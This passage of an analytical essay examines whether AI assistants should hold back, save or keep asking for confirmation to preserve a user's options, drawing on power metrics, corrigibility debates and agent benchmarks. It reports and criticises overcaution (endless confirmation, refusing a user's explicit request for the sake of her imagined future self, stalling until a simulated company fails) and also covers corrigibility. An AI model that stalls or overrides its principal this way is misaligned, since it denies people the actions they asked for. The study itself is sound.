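Someone who can be sure of reaching whichever of k goals she picks has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ (zeta), which is greater than 1, gives more weight to reliable options. Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2. At that value, a choice between two certain outcomes counts as 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, counts as 0 bits.

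This measure limits how many options the robot should offer. A robot that maximised empowerment would give people as many as possible, but real people choose badly from long menus. Heitzig and Potham assume that someone picks the item she wants from a menu of k with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β (beta) measures how reliably she chooses. Her power is greatest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β at 3 and ζ at 2, that is about 19 items. But she would then choose correctly only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent from a menu of five. The limit prevents endless menus, but it still allows far more choice than many people would want.

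Money has no similar limit. Heitzig and Potham consider it plausible that power, in bits, rises in proportion to money, because a person can pay others to make independent choices on her behalf. Every extra dollar would then increase Mara's power by the same amount. Their full objective gives each additional bit less weight, but never zero. A larger balance would therefore always add to the objective, and an assistant following it would stop saving only when the loss to Mara from waiting outweighed that gain.

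### Why delay still has a cost

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for individual power from a list of conditions, one of which they call delay invariance. Suppose Mara has more power in situation X than in situation Y. If everything she could achieve in either situation took the same extra time, she must still have more power in X. This condition requires the sum to raise each C to an exponent, as in C^ζ, because multiplying every C by the same number then multiplies every sum by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. Heitzig and Potham impose similar conditions when they combine power across people, over time and across uncertain outcomes.

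It would be easy to read "delay invariance" as meaning that delay doesn't matter, but it applies only when everything under comparison is late by the same amount. A delay of one step multiplies every C by γₕ and reduces individual power by

ζ × log₂(1/γₕ)

With γₕ at 0.99 and ζ at 2, each step of delay reduces the value of a choice by about 0.029 bits. A choice between four things is worth 2 bits now, but if Mara must wait 35 steps for it, it is worth slightly less than a choice between two things now. Mara's assistant can't use delay invariance to justify waiting another year to buy the workshop share, because delay invariance only applies to options that are equally delayed, and buying now and buying next year are not.

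The invariance affects how much weight the robot gives the distant future. The robot compares the long-term power that would follow from each action, and a delay common to all the actions doesn't change the differences between them. A loss of power therefore doesn't stop mattering just because it is far away. This protects people from slow disempowerment, but it could also lead an assistant to hold back today to preserve a choice that Mara won't face for decades.

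### How many times to ask

Heitzig and Potham use this measure to work out how many times a robot should check an order that may be a mistake. A person wants either A or B, and the robot doesn't know which. She gives an order, and the robot asks her to confirm it k − 1 times, so she states her choice k times in all. Each statement takes one step and is wrong with probability ε. If all k statements agree, the robot carries out the order. If not, they start again.

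Suppose she wants A. Each round can end in three ways:

- All k answers are right, with probability p = (1 − ε)^k, and she gets A.
- All k answers are wrong, with probability ε^k, and she gets B.
- The answers disagree, with probability q = 1 − p − ε^k, and a new round begins.

A round takes k steps, so its result is worth γₕ^k as much as an immediate one. Her capability at the start is therefore

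C = γₕ^k × (p + q × C)

and solving for C gives

C = γₕ^k × p / (1 − γₕ^k × q)

The calculation is the same if she wants B. The robot should choose the k that makes C largest. With an error rate of 10 percent, the results are as follows:

| Discount factor per step | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.8910 | 0.9639 | 0.9584 | 0.9410 | 0.9197 | 2 |
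| 0.999 | 0.8991 | 0.9854 | 0.9945 | 0.9938 | 0.9916 | 3 |
| 0.9999 | 0.8999 | 0.9876 | 0.9982 | 0.9992 | 0.9991 | 4 |

The best number of checks grows with patience, but slowly. For discount factors close to 1, Heitzig and Potham give the approximation

best k ≈ ln(1 − γₕ) / ln ε

At this error rate, reducing the penalty for delay tenfold adds only one confirmation, because each confirmation makes the robot about ten times less likely to carry out the wrong order. Every round has a fixed chance of being the last, so even with k at 4 the robot obeys after about six steps on average.

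How long six steps take depends on the length of each step. If Mara answers messages within a minute, the delay hardly matters. If the assistant asks her at monthly reviews, six steps take half a year. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, a loss of about 11 percent a year, only one confirmation is then worth waiting for.

With γₕ at 0.99, the best number of confirmations rises from zero when the person's error rate is 1 percent to one at 10 percent and two at 30 percent. It falls back to zero at 50 percent, because the person is then answering at random and her confirmations give the robot no information. According to Heitzig and Potham, a robot that maximised empowerment would never ask for confirmation, because empowerment doesn't account for human mistakes.

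*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) reports that in an earlier version of the model, with the same 10 percent error rate and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot asks back twice, so k is 3. That version's formula discounts the failed rounds but not the successful one, so it understates the downside of checking. The 2026 version discounts every round, and the robot asks back once.

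### What the impatient robot leaves out

In this model the robot is perfectly impatient, even though the person may be patient. It counts her power only at the moment when it chooses k. Once it has carried out her order, she can no longer choose between A and B, so her power over this decision falls from nearly 1 bit to zero. A robot that also gave weight to her later power might postpone that loss. At γₕ = 0.99, one more step of delay takes only about 0.03 bits from her but preserves most of a bit for that step.

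Heitzig and Potham accordingly expect k to rise further if the robot is patient, though they don't prove it. Whether it does depends on whether the model keeps counting periods after the robot has obeyed. In the 2026 objective, with the simplest parameter values, each period adds a penalty of ½ if the person has 1 bit of power and 1 if she has none, and the robot tries to keep the discounted total low. If the periods after the decision count forever, every step of delay replaces a penalty of 1 with a penalty of ½, so the robot always gains by waiting. If the count stops once the robot has obeyed, waiting adds ½ and postpones the final 1. This helps only if the robot's discount factor is below ½, so a patient robot would do better to finish sooner.

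The first version is more realistic for Mara, because her life continues after she buys the workshop share. Her assistant would then have the same reason to delay as one that counts bundles, but it couldn't plan to wait forever, because that plan would make her capability zero from the start.

The model also assumes that the robot commits to k in advance. Suppose instead that it decides again after every answer and always chooses whatever gives the person more power at the next step. If the robot obeys after she has given and confirmed her order, she will have 0 bits of power over this decision. If it asks once more and expects to obey after that, she will have about 0.8 bits, with the same 10 percent error rate and a discount factor of 0.99. The robot therefore asks again, and it faces the same comparison after her next answer.

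Even a perfectly impatient robot would behave this way. In the original model, the questions end because the robot has already committed to a number and so obeys, not because it is impatient. Heitzig and Potham show that under certain conditions the robot would choose to make this commitment. Without it, Mara could confirm the purchase every month and her assistant would still have a reason to ask again.

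## Does uncertainty about future wishes justify holding back?

Someone who wanted to defend an assistant that keeps asking, or keeps saving, could give an argument that sounds like ordinary prudence:

1. The principal's future wishes are uncertain.
2. Unspent resources and unmade choices serve most of the wishes she might have.
3. A later decision will be better informed.
4. Waiting costs little by comparison.

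So the assistant should wait and accumulate.

All four premises are plausible for Mara today, but none is tied to a date. A month from now, her wishes for the years ahead will still be uncertain, money will still be useful for most of them, and she will still know more a month after that. The same conclusion will therefore follow for as long as the premises stay true.

The clearest problem is with the premise about cost. If the workshop share would bring Mara $3,200 a year, waiting one more day costs her about $9, which is trivial next to the risk of wasting $50,000. Over ten years she loses $32,000, but no single day's comparison includes that total. The assistant should compare the cost of waiting a day with what it expects to learn that day, which is usually nothing.

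### Versions worth taking seriously

Christiano has defended gathering resources on the scale of whole societies. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers the claim that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to shape the distant future, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous one to gain about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is power that its holder can later use for whatever she decides she wants. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano gives an example of the kind of wish he has in mind for an AI to serve: "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". He also hopes that AI systems will handle competition on people's behalf, so that people can take their time deciding what they value.

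This reasoning is much weaker for one person's savings. In Christiano's setting, a group that doesn't gather influence falls behind rivals that do, but nobody is competing with Mara for the money in her account. A ten-year delay would also use up a fifth of the fifty or so years in which she could enjoy a workshop, but only a thousandth of one percent of a million-year future.

Christiano sees a danger in his own proposal. If AI systems protect everyone's resources no matter how badly the owners deliberate, some people may hold a great deal and never want to think seriously about what to use it for. Today, competitors who care more about influence would tend to overtake such people.

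Another serious version comes from research on assistance games, in which an assistant and a user act in the same environment and share a reward function that the assistant doesn't know at first (*AssistanceZero*, 2025). *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) illustrates this with a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but every pie needs dough, so it makes the dough at once, then waits to ask about the filling.

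The robot holds back only on the step that depends on the missing answer, and it uses up flour to reach that step. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) recommends the same pattern. Its ideal agent starts on plans that may have a large impact, pauses when an action would destroy option value, and seeks more information about the reward. The paper contrasts this agent with those whose reward includes a penalty for impact, which discourages them from starting such plans at all. By this standard, Mara's assistant should already have read the workshop's accounts, drafted the contract and found out when the council will rule.

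*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) works out how much weight an agent should give to staying flexible. In its model, the agent has a fixed probability, p, of learning the true reward function at each step. Until then, it should balance collecting reward on average across the goals it might have against preserving its power to pursue those goals later. Power matters a lot when p is high, because the agent will probably learn the goal soon. If the agent will probably never learn the goal, it should do what is best on average and stop preparing to learn it.

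### How uncertain the wishes are

People's wishes change more than they expect. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much they had changed in the past ten years or how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change over the past decade than they expected over the next. In one of the studies, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now. Faulty memory could explain part of the gap, but an assistant still has reason to doubt Mara when she is sure of what she will want at 44.

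An assistant can be unsure about some of Mara's future wishes and still be confident about others. She will almost certainly want a home, decent health and the company of people she likes, whatever she decides about woodwork. These are her equivalent of the dough. An assistant that knew nothing about her future wishes couldn't even hoard sensibly, because it couldn't tell whether money, a driving licence or a network of friends would serve her better. If it can rank those, it knows enough about her wishes to act on some of them now.

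### Goods with a date

Money does serve most of the wishes Mara might have, but that doesn't show how well it serves them. Suppose her father, who is 78, asks her to travel with him this summer, and the trip would cost her $6,000. Her assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she will come to value the trip at $15,000 and a 40 percent chance that it will mean nothing to her. The money would be useful either way, while the trip might turn out to be worth nothing to her. Yet the trip's expected value is $9,000, compared with $6,000 for the money.

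Next year her father may not be able to go. If Mara gets one such offer a year and the assistant turns down every one, she loses $3,000 a year on average, even though her savings could still be used for anything she might want. Other goods, such as having children, depend on her own age.

The same objection applies to Christiano's larger argument. Wei Dai points out in a reply to the essay that people could match their rivals' flexible influence and still lose most of what they want if timing is critical. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* adds that people also want to stay alive, to keep in touch with the rest of the world without losing their sanity, and to satisfy many other preferences. It also notes that some values require people to survive continuously, because only they can know what to spend the resources on in the end.

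An assistant that holds back except when it knows of a deadline will miss many of the goods that matter most to her. A defender of waiting can reply that the assistant could treat goods with deadlines as exceptions, so it would pay for the trip, keep the other $194,000 and carry on as before. This works well when the deadline is known, but nobody will tell her in advance which summer is the last one her father is healthy enough to travel.

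### News that waiting doesn't bring

A later decision is better informed only if information arrives in the meantime. A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose Mara's assistant can get her one of two things and can't undo the choice. It is 70 percent sure which she will want. The right one is worth 1 to her and the wrong one nothing, so acting now is worth 0.7. If the assistant waits, she has a probability p each year of telling it which she wants. With a yearly discount factor γ of 0.95, the value of waiting, W, satisfies

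W = γ × [p + (1 − p) × W]

because after a year Mara has either made up her mind or is back where she started. Solving for W gives

W = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

| Chance per year that Mara makes up her mind | Average wait | Value of waiting | Value of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 0.90 | 0.70 | wait |
| 20% | 5 years | 0.79 | 0.70 | wait |
| 10% | 10 years | 0.66 | 0.70 | act |
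| 5% | 20 years | 0.49 | 0.70 | act |
| 1% | 100 years | 0.16 | 0.70 | act |

The assistant is equally unsure of her wishes in every row of the table, so its uncertainty can't be what justifies the wait. The break-even point is a 12 percent chance per year. At a discount factor of 0.99, the break-even point falls to about 2.4 percent, so a very patient assistant would accept an average wait of about forty years.

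If p stays the same, so does the comparison between waiting and acting, and an assistant that waits this year should wait next year too. In practice, the assistant has to estimate p, and each year of silence makes it less likely that waiting will lead to a better-informed decision. Suppose it starts out thinking that Mara is equally likely to have a 40 percent chance of deciding each year or to never decide. After one year without an answer, the probability that she is the kind of person who might decide falls to 38 percent, and after two years to 26 percent. Another year's wait is worthwhile only while this probability is above about 31 percent, so the assistant should wait two years and then act on its best guess.

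Waiting doesn't help with some choices. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about most. Her best-known example is having a child. She argues that a prospective parent can't know beforehand what parenthood will be like for her, and that it may change her values. Another five years of reflection would leave her in much the same position. Paul suggests that she ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

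Waiting could still be useful if Mara spends the time gathering evidence. She can talk to people who left office jobs for a trade, and her assistant can look up how many of them went back. She would learn something about her chances, even if not how the life would feel. But she can collect most of this evidence in a few weeks, and after that the case for waiting is no better than it was.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a simpler version of the problem, in which a person discovers her tastes by trying things. She faces several slot machines and doesn't know how much she will like what each one pays. Each round she picks a machine, a robot sees her pick and decides which machine to play for her, and she finds out how much she likes the result. In simulations with 100,000 runs, a robot that had a correct model of how she learned improved the results for all four imperfect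 ways of learning that the researchers tested. But a robot that was programmed to assume she already knew her tastes, apart from occasional slips, could leave her worse off than having no robot, because it treated her early experiments as settled preferences.

*Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, by one of the paper's authors, concedes that the simulated people and their world were very simple. It also explains a further result, that the robot can help only if the person's actions convey enough information about which machine is best. If Mara never tries anything, she gives her assistant very little of this information.

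Waiting also limits what the assistant can learn. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) models a person whose preferences may change from one round to the next. The assistant sees the actions they both take and how well things turn out, but can't work out how well other actions would have done. An assistant in this position that always waits will collect years of data on how Mara fares when it waits, without learning how she would fare with a workshop.

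The assistant may even draw the wrong conclusion from its data. If Mara has stopped mentioning the workshop after ten years, the assistant could conclude that it was right not to buy it. But she may have lost interest because she had given up hope of getting it.

### What an open choice costs

Waiting often harms other people too. The workshop's owners can't plan next year's repairs until they know whether Mara's $50,000 is coming. A friend who would share her bench doesn't know whether to look for one elsewhere. Mara can't tell her employer whether she wants fewer hours. These harms don't show up on her bank statement either. The assistant can reduce them by telling everyone when a decision will come, as long as it keeps to that date.

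Several experiments suggest that keeping options open can also harm the person who holds them. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had people play a computer game with three doors. Each door led to a room where every click earned a small random sum. Players had a limited number of clicks, and going through another door used one up. In one version the doors were always available, while in the other a door shrank whenever the player clicked elsewhere and eventually vanished unless the player clicked on it in time.

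Players facing the shrinking doors switched rooms more often, although all three rooms paid the same on average. In a later popular book, Ariely put the loss at about 15 percent of earnings. Players kept switching more often even when they had more practice, knew more about the payoffs or could see plainly what switching cost. The last experiment suggested that players disliked losing a door more than they valued flexibility. An assistant that learns from Mara's behaviour could easily copy this habit and mistake it for a considered wish to keep her options open.

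*Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (Navarro, Tran and Baz, 2018) reports a similar result from a different game. A standard learning model described players well when every option stayed available, but players departed from it systematically when neglected options could vanish. Games with small stakes can't show how much people needlessly give up to keep careers or homes within reach, but the effect at least isn't limited to one laboratory's door game.

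In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) had students on a photography course make two prints and give one up. Some could change their minds over the next few days, while for others the choice was final. Those who could still swap liked the print they had kept less than those who couldn't. Other students expected that the chance to swap would make no difference, and when the researchers let students choose between the two arrangements, about two-thirds preferred to be able to swap. The samples were small and the choice was minor, so this is weak evidence about homes or careers, but it does show that people may ask for flexibility that makes them less content.

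The evidence does not show that people are generally better off with fewer options. Psychologists once reported that large assortments put people off choosing or left them less satisfied. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect close to zero, with wide variation between experiments. The case against waiting depends only on how long options stay open, which is a separate matter from how many there are.

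Shu and Gneezy (2010) directly tested the effect of having more time in *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences*. They gave people a voucher for a good pastry shop that was valid for either three weeks or two months. People with the longer voucher were more confident that they would use it, but only 6 percent did, compared with 31 percent of those with the shorter one. Each group had only about thirty people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. It is also the opposite of what the argument for waiting predicts, since the longer voucher gave people every option that the shorter one did, plus five more weeks.

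### Whose wishes count

So far, the assistant has been trying to predict what Mara will want, but she can also tell it what to do. Suppose she asks it in May to buy the share, and it holds off because she may feel differently next year. If that were a good enough reason, it would justify holding off on every instruction, since any wish may change, including the later one the assistant is waiting for.

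In *Corrigibility*, Christiano describes an AI that turns off when its overseer presses the button "because that's what the overseer prefers", without first asking whether the press is new evidence about some deeper goal. On this view, a present instruction is more than evidence, so Mara's request in May gives the assistant a reason to buy even if the assistant predicts that she will change her mind.

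"What she prefers" is ambiguous. In the discussion of *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Dai suspects Christiano of switching between narrow preferences, such as fixing an appointment for Tuesday, and much broader ones, such as gaining flexible influence. An AI that serves only narrow preferences may be safe but too short-sighted to compete, while one that serves broad preferences has much more room to interpret what she wants. Christiano answers that he means what a person would prefer on reflection. For example, someone may not know which resources will help her but still want her AI to gather them.

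Another participant in the discussion, riceissa, objects that a person who has reflected will disagree with her present self about many things, so an AI that follows her reflective views is likely to leave her present self unhappy. Christiano replies that the phrase was meant to refer to her actual preferences, and that he would rather have an AI that satisfied his own actual preferences than any other kind. He concedes that perhaps no process of reflection can capture them perfectly. The objection matters for Mara whichever account is right, because her assistant could refuse her request in May for the sake of a wiser version of her, whom nobody can consult.

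The assistant can respect her authority without obeying instantly. Heitzig and Potham's robot asks for confirmation when an order may be a slip, and one such check respects what she wants. She may also have asked for a delay in advance. If she told the assistant in January never to spend more than $20,000 within a week of a quarrel with her brother, then waiting a week after a quarrel in May carries out her instructions. "Keep my options open" was also an instruction, but it was vague and she gave it before she had decided anything. When she later names the share, the price and the week, the assistant can't use her earlier words to overrule her.

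### Acting on a wrong forecast

An assistant that accepts all these objections could make the opposite mistake and act on a wrong guess about what its user wants. Suppose Mara spends a month reading about Portugal to plan a holiday, and her assistant puts down $150,000 on a flat in Porto. The assistant in Du and colleagues' simulation made the same kind of mistake when it put a block on the true goal.

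Premature commitment is often harder to correct than delay. The assistant can stop waiting on any day while the offer lasts, but it may never recover the deposit. In the example with two possible wishes, acting at once on a 70 percent guess would lose more than a fifth of the attainable value if Mara had an even chance of making up her mind within the year. An assistant that did this for a million people would make an irreversible mistake for about 300,000 of them. Christiano worries about a similar error on a larger scale, where people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time".

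A wrong commitment can also be hard to detect later. After two years in Porto, Mara may have friends there and say she loves the flat, partly because people tend to grow fond of what they can't change. Her assistant would then count its guess as correct, just as it would have taken her silence about the workshop as proof that she never wanted it. Because it can't identify its mistakes from her later contentment, it has to judge its decisions by what it knew when it made them.

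The best evidence on which mistake is more common comes from people who were already torn over a decision. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) invited such people to let an online coin toss guide them, and they tossed more than 20,000 coins. On important questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner, people whose coin came up for change were more likely to make the change, and were happier six months later, than people whose coin came up against it. Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. His volunteers chose to take part and reported their own happiness, so the effect may be smaller in general. They had also thought of the change themselves, as Mara had with the workshop but not with the flat in Porto.

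## What has been observed in AI agents

Researchers have seen AI agents wait too long, search too long and leave money unspent. Showing that an agent did so because it valued open options is much harder, since an agent that can't tell when to act may behave the same way. An experiment can help only if its task makes the agent choose between keeping an option open and using it.

### Agents trained to widen a person's options

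Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid world to increase a person's power, using an earlier version of the measure described above. A locked door stood between the person and the square she wanted to reach. The robot treated every open square as a place she might want to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

This task gave the robot no reason to wait or to save the key. Opening the door did not rule out any other choice, the key had no other use, and each step of delay lowered the robot's score. The test would have been harder if the key had fitted two doors and broken after one use, because opening one door would then have ruled out opening the other.

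In Du and colleagues' earlier simulation, where the person was trapped among blocks, the assistant likewise used nothing up by moving a block. According to Heitzig and Potham, that simulation approximated empowerment by the spread of the positions a person would reach by moving at random, while Myers and colleagues (2024) estimated it from learned representations of the world. The newer method still estimates the same quantity, so the incentive not to spend Mara's last dollar remains.

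*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The assistant writes the predictable parts of a programmer's code and leaves the design decisions to her. To create training examples, the researchers start with text written by people. They use a language model to estimate how likely each continuation is, then keep the longest one whose overall likelihood stays above a threshold.

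Suppose the threshold is 50 percent and each word is 95 percent predictable. The assistant should write 13 words, because a fourteenth would bring the likelihood of the whole passage below 50 percent. If the fourth word depends on a design decision and is only 30 percent predictable, the assistant should stop after three.

When this assistant stops, the programmer can continue at once, so leaving the decision to her causes little delay. The assistant also has no money or other resources to accumulate. The method could still produce something like deferral if the threshold were too high. At 96 percent, the assistant in this example would write nothing. Mara's assistant could use the same approach to fill in the routine parts of her course application, but if she didn't look at the form for a month, leaving the rest to her would delay the application by a month.

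### Knowing when to stop looking

Agents sometimes act when they should hold back, which is the opposite of indefinite deferral. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task where the agent should act and one where it should hold back. On average, the models succeeded in 80.6 percent of the tasks that called for action and 59.1 percent of those that called for restraint. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, with 91.7 percent for action and 43.6 percent for restraint. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at restraint, with 79.0 percent against 76.5 percent for action.

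These figures don't rule out indefinite deferral, because each wait in a long series can look right on its own.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' reports of agent failures, including posts on Reddit. The agent kept running or sat idle without making progress in 1,017 reports (15.4 percent) and stopped too early in 301 (4.5 percent). The first group includes both agents that wait and agents stuck in loops, such as one that repeatedly tried to stop itself but couldn't. Users may also notice a loop that runs up a bill more readily than an assistant that quietly puts off a decision.

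*OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, contains a clearer case of waiting. After receiving a rejection, an agent wrote in its notes that it had to wait for another record. The rejection had imposed no such condition, but the agent relied on its note and was still waiting days later. Mara's assistant, in the earlier example, similarly copied a reminder from month to month. One case can't show how common the problem is, but it shows that an agent can wait because of a false belief, even if it places no value on keeping options open.

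*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) examined how well a model detects when it has enough information. The study used simulated medical consultations with 20 questions and answers. The model read each consultation one answer at a time and decided whether to stop. A separate model then made a diagnosis from the answers so far.

Without special training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rarely chose to stop, however much information it had. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) made it more likely to stop as a conversation went on, regardless of what the patient had said. A model that decides when to stop by the conversation's length will stop too early in some conversations and too late in others, even if its average stopping point looks sensible.

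Liu and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of nearly identical conversations. In one, the last answer made a correct diagnosis much more likely, so the model should stop asking questions. In the other, they replaced the last question with a less useful one, so the model should continue. They also added written explanations of the right decision. After this training, the model became much more likely to stop just after a decisive answer.

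On 102 test conversations of this kind, the untrained model chose correctly 57 percent of the time, slightly better than chance. Training on the pairs alone raised this to 85 percent, while training on pairs with explanations raised it to only 66 percent. However, the model trained with explanations did best in the full consultations. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model trained on pairs alone had overfit to the kind of example in its training data.

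On skin conditions, which the training had not covered, the version with explanations still beat a rule of stopping after a fixed number of questions. The untrained model and the ordinarily fine-tuned one did worse than that rule. An agent with poor judgement about when to stop may therefore do better with a simple limit.

Instructions may also encourage overlong questioning. To generate some of the training conversations, the researchers told an AI doctor to continue "until you're 100% confident of the diagnosis", which might keep it asking questions indefinitely if it took the instruction literally.

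### Putting a price on information

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can identify when it has enough information, but not whether it takes into account what it loses by gathering more. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested the latter in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, using Qwen3-8B. In their simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can check a box or commit to one, and each check multiplies the prize's value by a discount factor, γ. The best policy is to commit to the most likely box if its probability is above γ, and otherwise to check it.

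Suppose the probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 percent. If γ is 0.5, committing at once is worth 0.60 on average, while checking first is worth 0.45. If γ is 0.8, checking first is worth about 0.74, so the agent should check.

The researchers ran 100 games with and without telling the model the probabilities, and with and without letting it reason step by step before acting. The table gives the share of games in which it followed the best policy:

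| | Knew the probabilities | Did not know them |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned first | 94% | 23% |
| Did not reason first | 20% | 11% |

Lack of skill doesn't fully explain the 23 percent, because nobody could reliably follow the best policy without knowing the probabilities. But a model that was given the probabilities and didn't reason first reached only 20 percent, so it needed both the probabilities and reasoning.

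In a second task, the model could answer a factual question from memory or search for information first. Searching multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor that varied by question, between 0.1 and 0.65. The model was right 22.6 percent of the time from memory and 57.8 percent when it always searched, so for an average question, searching was worthwhile only if the factor was above about 0.39.

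When the model didn't reason first, it searched 97.7 percent of the time, almost regardless of the penalty for searching. Its average reward was 0.244, little better than the 0.226 it would have earned by never searching. When it reasoned first, it searched 61.4 percent of the time and earned 0.283. When it also received an estimate of its chance of answering correctly from memory, it searched 65.3 percent of the time and earned 0.293. The reward rose because the model searched more when the penalty was low and less when it was high.

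In a third task, the model had to write code to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could test the format first or run its code right away. It always tested first, even when a test carried a larger penalty than running the code. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on its results and both penalties. The average number of tests fell from 2.67 to 2.13 per task, but the model still never ran its code first. A trained model that also received estimates of the likely format sometimes ran its code first, and its reward was 3.5 percent higher.

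Needless testing was a small mistake in this task because it took only a few steps. An assistant with the same habit could do far more damage if each check meant waiting six months for a council ruling.

Agents can also receive more resources than a task needs. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a rule to decide how many software tools to give an agent before it starts work. In a simulated retail setting, the rule provided 4.4 tools on average instead of seven, and the agent completed about as many tasks. This is not evidence that agents hoard, because the agent didn't choose how many tools it had.

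### Running a company's finances

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 11 language models in charge of a simulated lending company's finances for 132 months. The company started with $15 million and failed if its cash fell below zero. Each month the agent could look up information and then either update the accounts, ask investors or lenders for money, or pass. New money took one to six months to arrive, so an agent that waited for an emergency to ask could be too late.

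Han and colleagues report that 16 percent of the models' runs lasted the full period, although their figures for the individual models average about 19 percent. Two experienced finance professionals survived every time. Some of the results were:

| Who ran the finances | Runs that survived | Months passed without action | Lookups per month | Average money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 100% | 2.3% | 0.2 | $207.1 million |
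| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 58.4% | 2.2 | $92.4 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 82.9% | 1.2 | $61.9 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 94.8% | 3.9 | $25.9 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 99.1% | 0.8 | $1.7 million |

The professionals acted nearly every month, but mostly to update the accounts. They asked for money in only 3.4 percent of months and succeeded three times out of four. Qwen3.5-9B asked four times as often but succeeded about a quarter of the time.

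In the GPT-5.4 run that the researchers describe in detail, the agent noticed in its first month that new loans were using up the company's cash. A forecast based on default assumptions then showed cash rising, so the agent dropped the concern and passed. For the next two years, it occasionally checked the cash balance or ran a forecast, but it never reopened the company's records. It said it was preserving cash and avoiding dilution, the reduction in existing owners' stakes when a company sells new shares.

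The company nearly ran out of money in month 34, then recovered without the agent doing anything. By month 58 it had only $550,000. The agent relied on the previous month's figure, wrote that cash was "healthy at $6.3M", and passed again. The company failed the next month.

Each check reduced the agent's final score by $5,000, which gave it a small reason not to check. But checking once a month for all 132 months would have reduced the score by only $660,000, while failure reduced it to zero.

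Qwen3.5-397B also waited too long to seek funding, though it kept analysing in the meantime. In the run that Han and colleagues describe, it repeatedly forecast the company's cash and looked up interest rates, but never brought the accounts up to date. It asked for money in month 33, when only $261,000 was left, and the company ran out of cash before the money could help. The agent did have a trigger for seeking funding, but the trigger didn't allow for the time funding took to arrive. More forecasts couldn't correct this, because the agent never checked its assumptions against the company's records.

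These runs show that inaction can ruin a company, but not that the agents were hoarding. The professionals held far more cash than the models, over $150 million at one point in the first 20 months, which protected them when conditions worsened between months 40 and 60. But the final score also included leftover cash, which made up about 90 percent of the professionals' average score. The agent had no way to spend spare money on anything useful or return it to the owners, so the test couldn't show whether an agent would ever give up a reserve it no longer needed.

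### Why a high balance can't reveal a hoard

Vending-Bench 2, a test created by Andon Labs, has the same limitation. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its main score is the money it has at the end, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Each model's score is the average of five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

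Suppose two agents each finish with $10,000. One kept its machine full but overpaid for stock. The other bought cheaply but left $2,000 unused from March onwards while its machine was half empty. They get the same score, although only the second held money it should have used. Idle money can lower the score by reducing sales, but so can bad pricing or an unreliable supplier. To find the cause, a researcher would need to see the agent's balance during the year and the profitable purchases it passed up.

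The final balance also can't show whether an agent releases money when it should. Nobody in the simulation is waiting to use the profits.

### A town where windfalls stay in the bank

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) observed the spending of 100 language-model agents in a simulated version of a lakeside district in Nepal, where the agents earned wages, ran businesses and bought things. In one experiment, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees. After 311 simulated hours, or about 13 days, they still held 96.7 percent of the money, estimated by comparing them with the agents who had received nothing.

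The researchers checked this against purchases. Agents with the grant spent an average of 200 rupees more than the others, or 4 percent of the grant, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. They compare this with human households, which typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall.

This is closer to hoarding than anything in the company simulation, because these agents could spend the money and didn't. But the experiment lasted only thirteen days, and the agents may have had little reason to buy more. The spending tools that the paper names are for buying food and paying other agents, and an agent doesn't need more food when it gets richer. The agents also held the money for themselves, so the experiment can't show how they would treat a principal who wanted to use it.

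The agents were passive in other ways too. When tourism increased, the businesses' revenue rose to 4.6 times its former level, but wages hardly changed and owners changed the prices of only about 0.3 percent of menu items. Raising a price doesn't use up a reserve, so a wish to save can't explain why owners left most prices alone. The agents may have just kept doing what they were already doing. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages, to see whether more of the revenue would reach workers, but they haven't tested this.

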